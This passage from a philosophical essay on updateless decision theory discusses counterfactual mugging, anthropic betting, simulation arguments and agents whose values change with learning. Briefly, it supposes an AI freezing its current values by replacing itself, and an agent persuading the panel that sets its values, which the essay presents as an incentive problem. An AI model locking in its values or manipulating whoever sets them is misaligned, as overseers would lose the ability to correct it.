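Garrabrant's claim does not depend on this example. He grants that updateless decision theory normally uses expected utility, but he sees no good argument that it has to. An updateless agent could have any complete ranking of lotteries and choose the policy whose lottery it ranks highest. In *Geometric Rationality Is Not VNM Rational*, he rejects the independence axiom in favour of a theory on which an agent sometimes prefers a lottery to each of its possible outcomes. For instance, the mother in Machina's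 example would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child.

If Garrabrant is right, the formal equivalence between updating and other descriptions holds in fewer cases than it seemed to. An updateless mother who chooses her policy for its fairness gives Abigail the treat on heads, while an updated mother tosses again. They act differently even though their choices affect neither what they observe nor what happens outside E. The guarantee that updated and updateless agents agree in such cases depends on the assumption that each world contributes a separate term to the total.

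Updateless decision theory arose partly from doubts about the independence axiom. In 2009, in *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Dai argued that the axiom does not seem to make sense for uncertainty about where one is in the world. Suppose a machine makes two copies of Anna, and each will receive a glove. She might slightly prefer a right-hand glove to a left-hand one, but if the other copy will receive a right-hand glove, a left-hand one would complete the pair. If a coin decided between the outcomes, only one would happen, so the gloves could not form a pair. Nesov pointed out that the problem extends to other kinds of uncertainty, and Dai published his theory two months later. He kept expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, as a temporary placeholder.

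Nesov agrees with Garrabrant up to a point. Arguments for expected utility require an agent's decisions to be coherent with one another, but a fully updateless agent makes only one decision, its choice of a policy. He says that to apply the requirement to this agent, we have to imagine that somebody prohibits most of its policies just before it chooses, and that it updates on this. Wakker ran into a similar difficulty when he asked what a resolute agent would do if its best option disappeared.

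But Nesov counts this against updatelessness as well. He thinks some kind of coherence between decisions is an important principle, even if it doesn't lead to expected utility in particular, and pure updatelessness has no place for it. Since the theory that updates does so without justification, he considers both theories incomplete, and neither can be used to refute the other.

### The case for refusing

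Anthony DiGiovanni defends updating in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024). He thinks an agent who can commit to paying Omega should do so, but an agent who simply finds itself facing the request should refuse. He sees no reason for the agent to decide as if it were still in an earlier position, because the world where the coin landed the other way does not exist.

He applies this to a series of bets that seems to show that updating is irrational. Researchers toss a coin on Sunday and put a woman called Beauty to sleep. On heads they wake her once. On tails they wake her twice, and the second time she does not remember the first. They offer her one bet on Sunday and another at each awakening:

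| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | $17 | −$14 |
| Bets at awakenings | −$19 | 2 × $6 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

Sunday's bet is worth $1.50 to her. When she wakes, she assigns tails a probability of 2/3 under one way of updating, because tails leads to twice as many awakenings. If she is also an evidential decision theorist, she expects to make the same choice at both awakenings, so accepting is worth (2/3) × $12 − (1/3) × $19, or about $1.67. She therefore accepts every bet and is certain to lose $2.

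DiGiovanni replies that if she can commit on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, the combined loss from the two bets does not show that she is wrong to accept the second one when she wakes. An evidential agent chooses the best available action, and on waking she can no longer choose a policy for the whole experiment. He admits that he cannot refute someone who holds as a basic principle that decisions should be best according to the prior.

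Another objection is that this kind of agent counts its evidence twice. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagines that you give a mathematical statement a probability of one half, and then a calculator that is wrong 1% of the time reports that it is true. Suppose 100 copies of you have such calculators, so that 99 see this report if the statement is true and one sees it if it is false. Updating gives odds of 99 to 1 that the statement is true. If you also care about all the copies' winnings, and reason that your choice decides 99 copies' bets if the statement is true and one copy's bet if it is false, you will accept odds of up to 9,801 to 1. Christiano thinks the right odds are clearly 99 to 1. An updateless agent bets at those odds because it counts the copies only once.

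This resembles the mistake Anna would make if she counted the same forecast in both her probabilities and her utilities. DiGiovanni denies that it is a mistake here, because how likely a world is and how much one's choice affects it are separate questions. He also points out that the objection depends on the agent's values, since someone who cares only about her own winnings can update and still bet at 99 to 1. He finds it strange that the right way to form beliefs should depend on how altruistic one is.

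Another argument applies to both updateless agents and the resolute agents of the previous section. In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley summarises a dilemma from Johan Gustafsson. When a resolute agent has to carry out its plan, it either acts against its current preferences, which seems irrational, or has changed its preferences to fit the plan, which does nothing to defend the original ones.

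An updateless Anna would answer that she does neither. Before the toss she preferred the policy of paying, and she still does. The dilemma works only if her "real" preference after tails ignores the heads outcome. So anyone who thinks she still has her preferences about heads, and that they bear on what she should do, will not accept it as an argument against paying.

### Payment as a commitment

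One can also recommend paying while conceding that it is irrational. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied (2026) suggests that updateless theories do not really compete with ordinary decision theory, because they concern how we should force our future selves to be irrational rather than which choices are rational. Everyone agrees that committing oneself before meeting a predictor can help, so Schmied proposes making a single "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

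This explains Anna's payment without assuming that she still cares about the heads world. She could update in the ordinary way, judge that paying is worth −$100, and pay because she is the sort of person who keeps this commitment. We could not then infer from her payment how much weight she gives to the heads world.

Schmied tests the idea on a case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. Omega has left you two transparent boxes, and you must take one. The right-hand box will cover your home in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. Omega put a bomb in the left-hand box if it predicted that you would take the right-hand one on seeing a bomb, and otherwise left the box empty. Its predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You see a bomb in the left-hand box.

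Under the prior, a policy of taking the left-hand box carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death, while a policy of taking the right-hand box makes hours of cleaning almost certain. If death is a trillion times as bad as the cleaning, the expected harm from the left-hand policy is only a trillionth as large. The updateless agent therefore takes the left-hand box, even with the bomb in it. Many people who would willingly pay Omega $100 find this absurd, although the reasoning is the same. Schmied thinks the choice is easier to understand as loyalty to one's past self. That may explain how a person could make this choice, but it doesn't show that she should.

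Dai objected in the comments on the post that we should not concede that we should make our future selves irrational until we have ruled out a better account of rationality, on which we should always do what is rational. Schmied replied that the framing was mainly a way to make conversations easier, and that he did not think it ultimately worked. He also suggested that rationality might have two aspects, one concerned with choices and the other with commitments. Dai was willing to consider this but worried that a compromise made to persuade people would leave them with a more confused concept of rationality.

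### An agent that may be the prediction

One commenter on Schmied's post could understand only one argument for taking the bomb, which is that you might be a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction.

If this is a live possibility, even a causal agent that updates can pay Omega. Suppose that on heads Omega predicts Anna's behaviour by simulating her and showing the simulation a coin that has landed tails. When Anna sees tails, she may be the real Anna in the tails world or the simulated Anna in the heads world. If she thinks these equally likely and wants the real Anna to have money in either case, paying is worth

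0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

This is the same sum the updateless agent calculated from the prior. But here Anna has conditionalized on everything she knows and cares only about worlds compatible with it. Seeing tails has not ruled out heads, because she would also see tails in the simulation. Her choice may also cause the prediction in the ordinary sense. So she meets both requirements for payment without giving any weight to a ruled-out world.

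*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) investigates how generally this approach works. CDT is causal decision theory, and the *ex ante* optimal policy is the one that is best by the prior. The paper starts with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it predicts that you will leave a second box containing $1,000. Under CDT, you should normally take both boxes, because the money is already there or not. But if you give a probability of one half to being the predictor's simulation, taking only the closed box is better by $499,500 in expectation.

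A predictor might not run simulations, so Cooper and colleagues also consider people and machines whose behaviour merely depends on the agent's policy. They allow an agent to believe that it might be one of these, even if that person or machine isn't a copy of the agent. They prove that if the dependence is differentiable, there are always such beliefs under which causal decision theory permits the policy that is best according to the prior.

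It may permit other policies too. A policy passes the paper's test if no small shift towards a single action would raise its expected utility under the prior, to first order. In counterfactual mugging, if Omega on heads pays out with the same probability p that Anna would pay on tails, the expected value of her policy is $4,950 × p. A small shift towards paying raises this value whenever p is below 1, so only certain payment passes. But in a version of the prisoner's dilemma that the paper analyses, three policies pass: never cooperating, cooperating about 36% of the time and cooperating about 88% of the time. The 88% policy is the best under the prior, and the 36% policy is the worst. The 36% policy passes because expected utility is flat at its lowest point, so no small shift makes a first-order improvement.

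The result does not extend to every predictor. If the predictor's behaviour can jump as the agent's policy changes, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs about its location would lead a causal agent to the best policy. Cooper and colleagues count beliefs as reasonable only if the agent takes seriously the possibility of being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and gives no credence to being in situations that cannot arise.

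Whether this justifies paying depends on why the agent holds the beliefs. If Omega really runs a simulation that Anna could not distinguish from her own life, she has an ordinary reason to think she might be in it. If Omega only studies her genes, it is harder to see why she should think she might be the prediction. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with anything certain to act as she does. They let an agent's beliefs about its location depend on its policy, though not on its utilities, and they are looking for beliefs that would justify a policy already known to be good. DiGiovanni would object that beliefs should be based on evidence, not on the choices they support.

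## Agents whose values depend on what they learn

In the Omega examples so far, Anna always started with the same ultimate values. We changed her utilities only to represent evidence about a coin or the weather. But evidence can also change what someone ultimately wants, and then it is less clear which utility function an updateless agent should use to judge its policies.

### Means and ends

Most changes of preference, like Anna's switch to ice cream after a dry forecast, leave the agent's basic values unchanged. In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* (2009), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn calls a desire *extrinsic* if the agent has it because she believes it serves some other aim, and *intrinsic* otherwise. A change in an extrinsic desire is as rational as the change of belief behind it. Most philosophers think a change in intrinsic desires cannot be assessed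 as rational or irrational, though Spohn disagrees.

Information can cause either kind of change. Suppose Anna reads about battery farms and stops buying eggs. If she already cared about animal suffering and has just learned that hens suffer, the change is extrinsic. If she already knew the facts and a vivid description made her care about hens for the first time, the change is intrinsic.

In 1977, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker tried to explain all apparent changes of taste without assuming that people's underlying preferences change. On their account, people who gave up shoulder pads had always wanted social distinction, and shoulder pads had stopped providing it. Franz Dietrich and Christian List reply that we could redescribe any change of preference this way if we distinguished finely enough between the things people choose. But the agent would then need beliefs and preferences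 about far more things, and her changes of preference would have to follow the rules of Bayesian learning.

Under those rules, if the value Anna puts on a holiday is her best estimate of its true value, it must equal the average of the values she might put on it later, weighted by their probabilities. She can value it at 10 if she thinks she is equally likely to value it at 0 or 20 next month, but not if she is certain that she will value it at 20. Parfit's nobleman is certain that he will become a rightist but remains a fervent leftist, so he is not treating his later views as better information.

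Spohn uses two stories to show that a change can obey this rule without being learning. In one, he has an even chance of having a disease. Treatment is worth 2 if he has it and −2 if he doesn't, while going untreated is worth −10 if he has it and 2 if he doesn't. Without more information, he should take the treatment, because its expected utility is 0 and that of going untreated is −4. A cheap test has a 25% chance of showing that he is ill, a 25% chance of showing that he is healthy, and a 50% chance of showing nothing. Taking the test raises his expected utility to 1.

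In the other story, his train leaves at either 8 or 11, and he can't find out which. Leaving home early has the same utilities as the treatment. He can write both times down tonight or trust his memory. If he trusts his memory, there is a 25% chance he will remember only 8, a 25% chance he will remember only 11, and a 50% chance he will remember both. His probabilities may change just as in the medical story, and tonight's are again the average of tomorrow's. But he should obviously write the times down.

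In this pair, the difference can be represented in his present beliefs. The test will show that he is healthy only if he is, whereas he might forget the 8 o'clock train even if that is the one he needs. Trusting his memory is therefore worth −1. Spohn grants that a finer model might distinguish between his examples, but expects that somebody could then construct new ones.

Spohn's examples of intrinsic change are harder to tell apart. A glossy brochure makes him want a €3,000 holiday, and he can commit to booking it or sleep on it and see whether the excitement lasts. In a foreign city he doesn't want the street hawkers' goods, and he can ignore the hawkers or listen and perhaps change his mind. Both times he can protect his present preference or give it an even chance of reversing. It seems reasonable to sleep on the holiday and to ignore the hawkers, but in neither case is there a hidden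 fact, like the time of the train, about which his later preference might be right or wrong. Spohn thinks the standard models leave out the agent's own judgement about whether she will be in a better or worse position to decide.

### Learning who one is

An agent with selfish values can come to want different things just by learning who it is. Suppose a machine will copy Anna overnight, and the two Annas will wake in rooms 1 and 2. The Anna in room 1 can then have one unit of pleasure herself or give two units to the other. (This is a version of a case from the discussion of *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post by Wei Dai.)

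The night before, Anna thinks she is equally likely to wake in either room. A policy of taking the pleasure is worth 0.5 to her and a policy of giving it is worth 1, so she hopes that whoever wakes in room 1 will give. But the Anna who wakes in room 1 gets 1 from taking and nothing from giving, so she takes.

We can call this a change of belief, because Anna valued her own pleasure throughout and only her probability of being in room 1 changed, from one half to one. Values that refer to "me", "here" or "now", as Anna's do, are *indexical*. We can also describe the change without indexicals. If x and y are the amounts of pleasure in rooms 1 and 2, Anna used to maximize ½x + ½y and now maximizes x. The two descriptions predict the same choices, as in the weather and die examples.

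However, Anna has ruled out being the woman in room 2, not that the woman exists. An updated agent that refuses to pay Omega disregards a world that (on most views) isn't real, whereas Anna disregards a real person who would have enjoyed the pleasure. Ngo's distinction between ceasing to consider something and ceasing to care about it does little to justify this.

Dai's post asks how anyone comes to have selfish values, since people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. He considers three designs for a selfish agent:

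- *Perception-based*: its utility depends on what it perceives. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, works this way.
- *Built-in*: it has a fixed utility function over states of the world, which contains a detailed description of the agent.
- *Narrowing*: it starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

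The narrowing agent explicitly does what Nesov said updating amounts to. If it wakes in room 1, it cares about both Annas until it sees the number on the door. Dai notes that neither the narrowing agent nor the perception-based one would pay Omega, so both would want to change themselves beforehand. The built-in design avoids this but doesn't describe humans. Dai suggests people might have started with one of the other designs and since turned themselves into built-in agents.

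Nesov replied that an agent doesn't need a description of itself, because it can use a pointer to itself. A memory address picks out whatever is stored at that position in a computer, and the same address on another computer picks out something else. This explains how a brain could be selfish from birth, but it doesn't resolve Anna's case. After the copying, the same pointer picks out a different woman in each room, so the two still disagree about who should get the pleasure.

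### Freeze, rewind or keep

An AI of the narrowing kind would replace itself with an agent that permanently wants what the AI wants now, since that best serves its current values. Dai points out that a person might instead decide that letting observations change her values was a mistake, and restore her earlier ones. Or she might keep her supposedly irrational decision theory, perhaps because she values having one that isn't too alien.

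To see how these options differ, suppose the machine will copy the Anna in room 1 again tomorrow night, and one of the new copies will get the same offer.

| What Anna does in room 1 | Today's offer | Tomorrow's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Freezes her present values | Takes 1 | Gives 2 |
| Rewinds to before the first copying | Gives 2 | Gives 2 |
| Keeps updating | Takes 1 | Takes 1 |

If she freezes her values today, they will cover both women she will become but not the woman in room 2. If she keeps updating them, each update will disappoint her earlier self. Rewinding her values avoids both results, but it is hard to know how far back to go. Dai observes that if she rewound them to before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. He does not conclude which option is right.

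Dai returned to the question in 2024 in an exchange with Anthony DiGiovanni, who thinks an agent that becomes updateless should use the prior it has at that moment. Dai imagined resolving now to use today's prior if he ever decides to become updateless. When he does, he might reason that he would have made the same resolution at 15 if he had known about the idea, and that since only historical accident kept him from making it, he may as well act as if he had. DiGiovanni answered that this would correct a mistake only from the point of view of a hypothetical earlier self, which he doesn't share. Another reader asked whether anybody would want their ten-year-old self to have such power over them.

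Spohn's missing judgement helps here because a ten-year-old is in a worse position to decide what matters. Before she entered the machine, Anna lacked only a room number, and it is hard to see how knowing it would make her a better judge of who deserves the pleasure.

Paul Christiano's position fits this. He would want to go on caring about his copies after learning which one he was, but he wouldn't particularly want to undo earlier changes in his values. He argues that if your preferences are about to turn at random into one of two sets, it is worth giving something up to have them turn into a suitable mixture instead. Anna's preferences are about to become either x or y, with equal probability. The mixture is ½x + ½y, which is what she already wants.

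Updateless decision theory does not settle the matter. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai says that the theory "solves" the problem of indexical values only by implicitly assuming that the agent has no such values. An updateless Anna could still care more about the woman in room 1, but would have to do so whichever room she woke in.

### Choosing a policy and a way of learning values

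Richard Ngo's doubts about UDT2 apply to all kinds of values. Under that theory, an agent with knowledge Y and utility function U acts on P(Y), where P is the policy that looked best for U given an earlier state of knowledge, X. Ngo found it suspicious that the agent sets aside most of what it knows but keeps all its current values.

He first tried withholding U from the earlier agent. The agent would then choose a policy that takes both Y and U as inputs, to do well by all the utility functions it might come to have. But it would have to weigh those functions against one another, as if dividing goods among different people, and there is no standard way to do that. Multiplying one of the functions by 1,000 would leave the preferences it represents unchanged but give it 1,000 times the influence on the total.

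Ngo therefore let the earlier agent choose a value-learning rule, V, along with its policy. V turns each state of knowledge into a utility function, on scales that allow comparison. The agent would look for the pair for which P(Y) scores highest under V(Y), on average over the situations that X predicts. Ngo withdrew this version without explaining why. Its obvious fault is that V is the only measure of how well the agent does, so the agent can get a perfect score by picking a rule that gives the highest utility to whatever happens.

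He corrected this by requiring the agent to also go back to an earlier set of preferences, U′, which includes preferences about how its values should develop. The agent then chooses P and V to maximize U′. Suppose Parfit's nobleman does this at 25. If his U′ contains only his politics, he will choose a V that keeps him on the left. If he also wants to hold whatever opinions he would reach after years of honest study, he may choose a V that could move him to the right.

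An earlier self could now tell you to change your utility function. Ngo wondered whether this was any stranger than being told to change your policy, given that some process gave you your values. He thought it brought the theory closer to ethics, but it also made him suspicious of the whole idea of returning to an earlier agent and letting it make commitments.

Nesov thought the original theory already had an answer. The point of going back to X was to preserve the preferences the agent had in X, so a different current utility function is a bug and has no effect on an agent that follows the theory. On this reading, Ngo's final version changes less than it seems to. The agent still acts on its earlier preferences, but these may now include a preference for its later ones to be different.

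### Paperclips and lollipops

Martín Soto suggested that the agent could avoid the problem by treating U as an unknown quantity and everything it cares about, such as dogs or apples, as a means of getting more U. It might later learn that dogs provide a lot of U, or that apples do. Soto didn't think real agents deliberate like this. He also warned that worlds "in which you care a lot about easy things" would dominate such an agent's decisions.

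Suppose an agent can make either 1,000 lollipops or 100 paperclips, and is unsure which of them matters. If q is its probability that lollipops matter, and one lollipop would matter as much as one paperclip, the expected value of making lollipops is 1,000q and that of making paperclips is 100(1 − q). The agent therefore makes lollipops whenever q is above 1/11, even if it is 90% sure that paperclips matter.

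Ngo accepted this because he thought updateless agents already do much the same. In his example, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard to make in world L, and the reverse is true in world P. You want only paperclips, and you are in L. An agent that wants only lollipops tells you that, before it knew which world it was in, it committed to giving all its resources to paperclip-maximizers in P if they would give it all of theirs in L. It now asks you for all your resources.

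Let the worlds be equally likely, and let each agent have enough resources for 1,000 of the easy item or 100 of the hard one. The number of paperclips is then:

| | In L | In P | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bargain | 100 | 1,000 | 550 |
| Bargain | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The lollipop-maximizer gains just as much. An updateless agent therefore gives up the 100 paperclips, while an updated agent in L sees only the loss. Soto added that the answer depends on the prior, and that there is no privileged way to choose one. With these numbers, an agent should give up the paperclips if its prior probability for P is above 1/11.

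This is the same threshold as before, because both agents are risking 100 of one thing for a chance of 1,000. But the agent that is unsure of its values must also decide how many paperclips a lollipop is worth. If it values a lollipop at a hundredth of a paperclip, it should make lollipops only if q is above 10/11. The paperclip-maximizer needs no exchange rate because it compares paperclips with paperclips. So the bargain shows that an agent with settled values can have reason to take the risk, but it doesn't solve Ngo's problem of comparing utilities.

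Ngo didn't think one should agree to every deal of this sort. If a pain-maximizer said that pain was easier to create here than pleasure, and asked for all your resources, you would be "nuts" to agree. Suppose it offered a matching commitment, and you want pleasure as much as you want to avoid pain. In the world where pain is easy, giving up your resources means 100 fewer units of pleasure and 1,000 more of pain, a loss of 1,100. In the world where pleasure is easy, you get 1,000 more units of pleasure and 100 fewer of pain, a gain of 1,100. At even odds, your expected gain is zero. The earlier deal was attractive because neither side minded what the other was making.

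Soto agreed that there is no sharp line between good and bad deals of this kind, but he thought this counted against the framework. An agent that only maximizes expected value has to accept every deal its beliefs favour. It might avoid the absurd ones by never holding extreme beliefs, but in his view that hides the problem in how the agent forms its beliefs.

### Learned values as observations

Soto also replied that Ngo's proposal doesn't require a new theory. An updateless agent could treat what it learns about its values as one more observation, like a number in the corner of its vision, and choose a policy for each number. Ngo objected that there is no such number, because an agent can't learn what is worth wanting from experience without a rule for interpreting it, and V is that rule. Soto agreed, but said that once somebody has supplied V, the ordinary updateless theory is enough to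 choose the policy.

This works only if the agent can't influence what it learns from V. Suppose an agent in L will ask a panel tomorrow whether to make lollipops or paperclips. If it measures its success by whatever the panel says, it should persuade the panel to say "lollipops", because it can make ten times as many lollipops as paperclips. If it goes by its present values and wants paperclips, it should persuade the panel to say "paperclips". Either way, it isn't trying to find out what the panel would have said if left alone. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) says that when an agent updates its values by learning, it selects the values it will come to have. Anna has no similar reason to interfere with a weather forecast, since persuading the forecaster to say "dry" won't stop the rain.

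Soto himself thought the model suited only "completely crystallized rigid values". The agent chooses V at the beginning of time and never revises it, whereas people develop their values slowly, while their concepts and ways of planning also change. V could be as general as "run a copy of me thinking about ethics", but then everything interesting about how values form would happen inside V, and the theory would not describe it.

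Dietrich and List's own theory of preference change has a similar limit. In their theory, an agent has a fixed ranking of sets of reasons, and her preferences change when different reasons become salient to her. A student might prefer medicine while thinking about its brilliant professor, and physics while thinking about how much mathematics it contains. But if mathematics counts as a drawback in her fixed ranking, no shift of attention can make her love it. The ranking would have to change, and the theory has no account of how that could happen.

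Other models don't assume a fixed rule that determines how preferences change. Sven Ove Hansson's model starts with a new preference and makes the smallest adjustments that keep the agent's other preferences consistent with it. Richard Bradley extends conditionalization so that an agent can start from new desirabilities as well as new probabilities and work out what follows for her other attitudes. Because these models take the initial change as given, they can describe one that nobody foresaw, but they are little help to an updateless agent, which has to choose its policy in advance and so needs some idea of which changes to expect.

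The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can always have such an idea. She argues that you can't know what it will be like to be a parent, or what you will then care about, until you are one. Her critics reply that other parents can tell you a lot about how much you are likely to value it.

Even someone who could predict her later values would still have to decide how much weight to give them. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Richard Pettigrew recalls his own long decision about whether to adopt a child, and argues that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. A University of Bristol summary of the project compares this to combining the judgements of several climate scientists, and proposes a weighted average of the selves' utilities. Suppose someone now assigns a utility of 6 to remaining childless and 2 to adopting, but as a parent would assign them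 1 and 9. With equal weights, adopting wins by 5.5 to 3.5. If her present self has three times the weight of her future self, remaining childless wins by 4.75 to 3.75. The average also requires a common scale for the two selves, which is the difficulty Ngo met when he withheld U. Pettigrew's 2017 manuscript of *Choosing for Changing Selves* treats combining utilities as a separate problem.

### The same agent with new evidence

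The claim that updating is equivalent to a change of preferences compares one agent before and after it learns something. If the agent's values may change too, we have to say what makes it the same agent.

By the strictest standard, an agent remains the same agent only if it keeps the same prior and the same utility function over worlds. The selfish Anna then becomes a different agent when she reads the number on her door. We could instead say that she is the same agent because she always wanted "my pleasure", but that phrase applied to both women the night before and to only one of them in the morning.

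A looser standard requires only that the agent keep the same V. Parfit's nobleman could then count as one agent who learns that he is 50 and adopts the values V prescribes for that age. But once any life was over, we could write a V that fit it. The standard is meaningful only if the earlier self would have accepted V, and U′ adds this requirement in Ngo's final version.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* looks for continuity in a person's large-scale, ongoing concerns. Someone can change many of her preferences and still be answerable to those concerns. If she changes so much that she has no such concerns left, her choices over time may be bound to conflict.

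As with Omega's game, we can ask whether the earlier self would give something up to prevent the change. The nobleman would if he wanted only to stay on the left. He would not if he had hoped to follow his studies wherever they led, and in that case his political conversion is ordinary learning by this test. Anna would give up as much as half a unit of pleasure to stop a room number from changing what she does, so even reading the number on a door can be a change of values that she has reason to resist.
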